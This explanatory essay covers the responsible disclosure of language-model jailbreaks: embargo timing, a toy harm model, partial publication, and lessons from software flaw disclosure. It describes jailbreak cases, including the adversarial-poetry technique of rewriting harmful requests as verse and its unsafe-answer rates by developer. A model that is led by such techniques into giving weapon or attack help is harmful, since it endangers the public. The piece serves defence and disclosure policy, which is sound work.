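Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a related safeguard for ordinary jailbreak reports. A finder who disputes a developer's rating could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would publish statistics on how often it did so. The same rule would help after a staged release, since a developer could otherwise let outside experts test a technique and then ignore their findings.

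### Announcing before testing

Pliny announced his technique before anyone else had publicly confirmed it. The announcement immediately brought him attention, which he would keep even if no one ever tested the technique. Critics made a similar complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, accusing OpenAI of using the model's supposed danger to promote its work.

A finder who announces a technique early may attract testers they would not otherwise meet, and warns users not to rely too heavily on safeguards. But attackers also learn that such a technique exists, which may encourage them to look for it. In Pliny's case, the announcement could even bring about the bans he fears, because officials may not wait for evidence before reacting to a claim that a technique works on every model.

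It is usually better to publish only a hash of the technique until at least one independent tester has reproduced it. A finder who has already gone public can still set a date by which the testers will report, and promise to let them publish a failure to reproduce it. Without a date, the claim can stay impressive indefinitely because nobody has had a chance to disprove it.

### Leaving out the developers

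Pliny invited four kinds of expert but did not specifically mention the companies whose models he says he can jailbreak. Some of the experts who replied may work for those companies, and he may have contacted others privately. If he has not, outside testing could confirm a serious weakness while leaving every user exposed to it.

A finder may go to outside experts first because developers sometimes ignore reports or dispute their severity, and a verdict from respected experts is harder to dismiss. The finder may also see little point in reporting a technique they believe can't be patched. But a classifier might still block most uses of it, and only the developers can find out whether it would.

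Fear of bans justifies caution about what governments receive more than it justifies withholding the technique from developers. Pliny could give it to all the affected companies at once and leave the testers to brief officials on the results.

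## When should a technique be published, and how much of it?

Once outside experts have confirmed that a withheld jailbreak works, the finder has to decide how much of it to publish, and when. Publication helps anyone who can act on the information, including developers who never received a report, officials deciding whether to trust a model, and people who want to make a nerve agent.

### The case for publishing

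A publication date pressures companies to fix a flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given companies 90 days before it publishes the details. Around the start of 2020, Security Magazine quoted the team as saying that companies fixed 97.7% of its reports within the deadline and had become much quicker over the previous five years. No comparison group received similar reports without a deadline, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from the threat of publication. But a company that ignores an email about a chemical-weapons jailbreak, as xAI seems to have done, faces no such deadline.

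Publication also lets other people check the claim and build defences. Peng and colleagues' rapid-response method, for instance, requires an example of the jailbreak. If one is published, a small developer that the finder never thought to contact could use the method, as could a business that runs an open-weight model and wants to add its own filter.

Users and governments can decide what to trust a model with, even though they can't retrain it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want policymakers and the public to learn that jailbreaks exist once it is safe to tell them. They think disclosure would also give regulators a basis for requiring fixes by a deadline.

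Secrecy achieves little if attackers already have the technique. According to The Indian Express, some people who discover a jailbreak keep it to themselves so that they can use it before companies close the loophole. The developer and its users then don't know about it.

### The case for holding back

A jailbreak can be much easier to copy than a software attack. In November 2026, the security company Calif published a flaw in Java, the software that runs many business applications. It released code that triggers the error but held back its working attacks on particular products. Each application needs its own attack, according to Mediasat's *Security startup Calif finds critical Java flaw, Oracle patches it* (2026), and Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, believed this would give administrators some time. A published jailbreak may give developers no such time, because anyone can paste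 it into the model it was written for.

The fix may also be slow or partial, and some misuse is irreversible. A chemical attack can't be undone the way a hacked website can be restored from a backup. Publishing too early is harder to correct than waiting too long, because the finder can't take the technique back.

Publication doesn't always lead to attacks. In November 2026, a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse, who has a long-running dispute with Microsoft, published a Windows flaw without warning. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone exploit it. But the flaw only helps someone who can already run programs on the computer, so it is less tempting to attackers than a technique that works from any chat window.

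### Software deadlines are getting shorter

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines for the software flaws they report to other companies. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* give the terms:

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
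|---|---|---|
| Previous deadline | 90 days to fix the flaw, then 30 for users to install the fix | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days now, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| Extra time after a fix | None | 30 days before publishing full technical details |
| Does severity change the deadline? | No | Yes |

Project Zero gives three reasons, all to do with language models. Attackers can find flaws faster, and are more likely to find the same ones as researchers. They can also work out an attack from a patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret afterward may only give users a false sense of safety. The team itself now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, which leaves it little time to negotiate over each one.

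The companies that receive these reports worry that a sudden change would expose flaws they haven't fixed yet. They also say it could push them to fix Project Zero's findings ahead of more serious flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

Keeping a jailbreak of a commercial model secret for a while after the fix is more reasonable than doing the same for a software flaw, because Project Zero's argument about patches doesn't apply well to these jailbreaks. Attackers can find a software flaw by downloading the patch and comparing it with the old version. OpenAI runs its classifier on its own servers, so attackers have to send it prompts and see what it blocks, which is a much slower way to reconstruct a technique they have never seen.

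Under its new deadlines, Anthropic will give another company 30 days to fix a serious software flaw, but its policy for flaws reported to Anthropic sets no date after which outsiders may publish them. Jailbreaks may need a longer deadline than software flaws, but that doesn't justify having no deadline.

From December 2026, Google's reward programme will automatically publish new reports that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says this will help other researchers learn. The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, but it shows that a company can pay well for a report and still publish it later.

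### Two embargoes that leaked

Two important software embargoes failed within a month of each other in late 2026. The first concerned PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers at Calif and the security company Wiz found two critical flaws in August, and the PHP team planned to release patches on 21 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* gives most of the timeline:

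- On 17 October, someone tried to use the flaws against a decoy server that Amazon runs to study attackers. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them.
- On 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News posted some information about the flaws.
- Early on 21 October, about 12 hours before the planned release, several attack programs reached Amazon's decoys.
- Cloudflare, which protects websites, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release. It counted tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and the total later reached millions.

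An attempted attack may fail, and many of the attack programs didn't work. But Root.cz's Czech report *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* says two researchers later confirmed a successful attack on a decoy server.

The people in the embargo didn't agree on when it ended. TechRadar's *Website admins across the world bracing for impact* (2026) quotes one security expert who said it ended on 20 October and another who said Thursday, the 22nd. The PHP team's date was the 21st. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that the security company Chainguard allegedly published software containing the fixes a few hours early.

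The second embargo, on Calif's Java flaw, broke on 17 November, when Calif published early because some information had leaked. Oracle released its patch the same day. An expert quoted in Cybersecurity360's *Java4Shell* (2026) pointed out that a proposed fix had been visible in a public code repository since September. Anyone who understood the fix could have studied the flaw for almost two months. Even so, nobody had reported an attack using the flaw a day after the disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*.

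Finders and developers should plan for a leak before they begin an embargo on a jailbreak. They can write a short public notice in advance and agree on a single end date for the embargo, with a time zone. Each developer could also prepare a strict temporary classifier to switch on if the technique gets out. It would block many harmless requests, but users might tolerate that for a few days.

### How soon will someone else find it?

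Embargoes also fail when an outsider finds the same flaw. In a blog post quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said it is seeing flaws rediscovered more often as models improve, but it gave no rate. Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023.

Google's fifteenfold rise in duplicates is less alarming than it sounds, because duplicates grow faster than the number of reports. Four times as many people looking for the same flaws make about 16 times as many pairs, so duplicates could rise fifteenfold even if any two researchers were no more likely than before to find the same flaw. A count of duplicates also doesn't measure the chance that an attacker finds a particular flaw before it is fixed, which is what matters for an embargo.

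Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks. Anthropic is in a good position to estimate one, because its bounty pays only for new jailbreaks, so it must check each submission against earlier ones. It could publish the share of valid submissions that repeat a technique it already knew, and how many months apart the reports arrived. It would first have to decide when two jailbreaks are the same, since two people may express the same idea in different words.

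How quickly others rediscover a jailbreak probably varies a lot between models. FAR.AI's random search found so many universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 that keeping one secret would do little to protect it. The search found none on Claude Fable 5, so a technique that works on that model may stay private for longer, although a skilled attacker wouldn't search at random.

### Why software rules may not suit jailbreaks

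Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research does more to enable misuse or to protect against it. Their answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would discover the same thing anyway. They argue that AI researchers borrowed their views on publication from computer security, where publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, and they warn against assuming the same of AI.

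Their argument is about research in general, but it fits jailbreaks well. Publishing makes the most difference to attackers who could use a technique but couldn't have found it themselves. This group is fairly small for a complicated software flaw, because turning the flaw into an attack also takes skill, but for a jailbreak that anyone can copy, it includes nearly everyone who wants harmful answers.

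How much publishing a technique helps defenders depends on the fix. If a developer can block the technique within a week by retraining a classifier, a private report gives that developer the full method it needs. Publishing the method after the fix lets other developers test their models and adds little risk, unless close variations still work or many people run vulnerable open-weight models.

Some techniques have no full fix, like the earlier example that exploits a model's skill at following long instructions. Publishing such a method gives attackers something they can use that day, but it doesn't help the developer, who already has the method and still can't fully block it. Customers couldn't do much with the method either. They could act on the news that the weakness exists, for example by keeping the model away from sensitive work, and a government could respond to that news by asking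 for stricter account checks.

So Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies much more to the second technique than to the first. The warning is mainly a reason to withhold the method, since people can use the other facts about a jailbreak without knowing the method.

### A simple model of timing

The case for waiting is strongest while developers are still fixing their systems. Once the fixes stop, further delay mostly keeps defenders ignorant, while other people go on searching for the technique. A simple formula captures this trade-off:

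harm from publishing after *t* weeks = *A* × *u*(*t*) + *d* × *t*

Here *u*(*t*) is the share of systems still unfixed after *t* weeks, and *A* is the harm that publication would cause if every system were unfixed. The harm from each week of secrecy is *d*, which covers attacks by people who rediscover the technique and mistakes by users who don't know about it. With invented values of 100 for *A* and 2 for *d*, two jailbreaks might compare like this:

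| Weeks before publication | Quick fix: share unfixed | Quick fix: total harm | No full fix: share unfixed | No full fix: total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 20% | 24 | 90% | 94 |
| 4 | 5% | 13 | 80% | 88 |
| 8 | 2% | 18 | 65% | 81 |
| 12 | 2% | 26 | 60% | 84 |
| 26 | 2% | 54 | 60% | 112 |

The best of these dates is week 4 for the jailbreak with a quick fix and week 8 for the one without a full fix. The finder should keep waiting as long as each extra week cuts the unfixed share by more than *d*/*A*, which is two percentage points here. For the second jailbreak, the unfixed share falls more slowly than that after week 8, even though most systems are still vulnerable.

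The share of systems left unfixed can level off before it reaches zero, as with PHP. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), 73% of PHP installations were running versions without active support. Another month of secrecy would not have helped owners who never update. The same problem arises with jailbreaks of open-weight models, because old copies remain vulnerable after newer versions are fixed.

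The formula also helps explain why Project Zero ignores severity when it sets deadlines. The team argues that severity changes a flaw's impact on users but not attackers' chance of finding it. If a flaw is ten times as dangerous, both *A* and *d* rise tenfold, and the best week to publish stays the same.

This reasoning fails for a jailbreak that users can't protect themselves against. The formula assumes that publication ends the harm from secrecy, but most of that harm may end once people know that the weakness exists and which models have it. The finder can therefore set separate dates for a summary and for the full method. Suppose that the summary would do only a tenth as much harm as the method (10 instead of 100) but would end 1.8 of the 2 points of weekly harm. Publishing the method later would end the other 0.2. Over a year, the results are:

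| | Quick fix | No full fix |
|---|---|---|
| Best week for the summary | 2 | 0 |
| Best week for the method, if the finder publishes it | 8 | 12 |
| Harm from publishing the method that week | 3.6 | 62.4 |
| Harm from withholding the method all year | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Better choice | Publish the method | Withhold it |

Now the jailbreak without a full fix should be summarized first, because there is less to gain by waiting. Its method should stay secret for the whole year. With these values, secrecy would do less harm than publication for about six years, and by then the affected models would probably be out of service.

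Nobody can measure *A* and *d*, so the formula can't give a real finder a publication date. It is more useful for showing which facts would change the answer. For instance, if the summary gave away half as much as the method, the best time to publish the summary in the second case would be week 8 instead of week 0. If attackers were already sharing the technique, withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

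### How much to publish

A finder has several options between silence and full publication:

| What the finder publishes | What defenders can do with it | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That the jailbreak exists | Ask developers about it and plan for safeguards to fail | A reason to search |
| Affected models and success rates | Choose a safer model and see whether fixes work | A list of the best targets |
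| The general class of technique | Look for similar weaknesses in their own products | A direction for the search |
| Redacted examples | Judge how serious the answers are | Possibly some of the wording |
| The full method | Reproduce the result and build defences | A working attack |

Project Zero announces that a flaw exists long before it publishes the details. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team names the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. This suits jailbreaks well. A notice that someone had reported a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 to OpenAI on 1 June would put pressure on OpenAI without helping an attacker much. Pliny's announcement gave attackers a similar hint, but it didn't name a company that had received a report and been given a deadline.

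Success rates by model are useful to customers, but their value to attackers depends on when they are published. If a table published before a fix shows that a jailbreak works 95% of the time on one chatbot and 5% on another, attackers can use it to choose a target. Once the developers have had time to fix the problem, customers can use a table of this kind to see which company did.

A model's redacted answer is usually safer to publish than the redacted prompt that produced it, provided that a specialist in the subject has checked the answer first. The answer can show that the model gave real instructions for a weapon without revealing the instructions or how the finder got them, while even a redacted prompt shows part of the technique.

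Before publishing a description of a technique's general class, the finder could give the description to a red-teamer who hasn't seen the technique and ask them to rebuild it. If they succeed in an afternoon, the description reveals too much.

### The poetry study

In one of the best-known jailbreak papers, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) withheld their prompts but named the technique in the title, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. In November 2025, they tested whether 25 models from nine developers answered harmful requests more often when the requests were in verse. Each model received each prompt once, with no follow-up messages.

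In the first test, the team wrote 20 poems in English and Italian covering CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and ways for an AI system to escape human control. On average, the 25 models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none. Twelve models reached 75%, the threshold FAR.AI later used for a universal jailbreak, so "universal" overstates the results for the other 13.

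The second test was larger and had a proper comparison. The team took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and had an AI model turn each one into verse. Unsafe answers rose from 8% for the plain requests to 43% for the poems. The increase varied greatly by developer:

| Developer | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers to poems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
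| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Three AI judges labelled the answers by majority vote, and people checked 600 of them. An answer could count as unsafe if the model merely went along with a harmful request, so the rates don't show how often a model gave accurate and usable instructions. The same rules applied to the plain requests, though, so the increase is harder to dismiss. The models are now old, and these figures don't describe their successors.

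Bisconti and colleagues withheld their poems for safety and printed a harmless one about baking a cake to show the form, so nobody else can check the 62% figure. A reader can't tell whether the poems kept the original meaning, or whether a few unusually good ones account for much of the result. The larger test is easier to repeat because the benchmark and the judges are available to others, but it can't be fully repeated because the team used five of the withheld poems as style examples when it had the requests rewritten.

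Withholding the poems probably did little to stop imitators. Within a month, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) had applied the technique in another language. It cites a newspaper's description of the technique as open to anyone who can write simple verse. In this case, naming the class of jailbreak revealed most of the method, so the team gained little safety by withholding the poems and lost a good deal of outside checking.

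The team could have given the poems to a few independent testers and published their findings alongside the paper. That would have given readers better grounds for believing the 62% figure without making the poems public. Outside testing would be even more useful for a technique like Barton-Cooper's, which is much harder to guess from a short description.

### When no fix comes

A finder whose deadline passes without a fix can publish anyway, ask a third party to decide, or withhold the method for good.

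Project Zero publishes vulnerabilities on a fixed date, even if the company hasn't patched them. This rule is simple, and it stops a company from delaying publication by promising a fix next month. It works because companies believe the team will keep to it. But threatening to publish the full method is a bad idea for a jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons. Publication would hurt the public far more than the company, so the finder would probably back down, and the company would know that.

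A threat to publish the facts about the company's response would be more credible than a threat to publish the technique. At the deadline, the finder could name the affected models, report how often the technique worked on them, and say when the company received the report and what it did. That would embarrass the company without showing anyone how to use the technique.

The finder also has to decide what counts as a fix. In 2020, Project Zero's policy was to add details of an incomplete fix to the existing report without setting a new deadline. The same rule would suit jailbreaks, because most fixes for them are partial. Otherwise, a developer could block one version of a technique, get another 90 days, and do the same with every variation.

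Some flaws deserve more time before publication. Project Zero has allowed extra time for rare hardware flaws, and Anthropic says it will agree on a timetable when a fix is hard to deploy or requires a change to a technical standard. A jailbreak that exploits a basic ability of the model is similar. But the company shouldn't be the one to decide whether its own flaw gets extra time.

An outside coordinator and two or three experts could decide when to publish a jailbreak technique and how much of it to release. Anthropic already plans to take a software flaw to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days. For jailbreaks, the group could review each case every few months, checking whether the unfixed share was still falling, whether anyone else had found the technique and whether the affected models were still in use. They could then extend the embargo, release more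 detail or close the case.

It makes sense to withhold a method permanently when it gives real help with mass-casualty weapons, no good fix exists and outsiders could do little good with the details. The finder should still publish that the method exists and give a copy to a coordinator who can test new models against it. If only the finder has a copy, a developer could release another vulnerable model and nobody would check.
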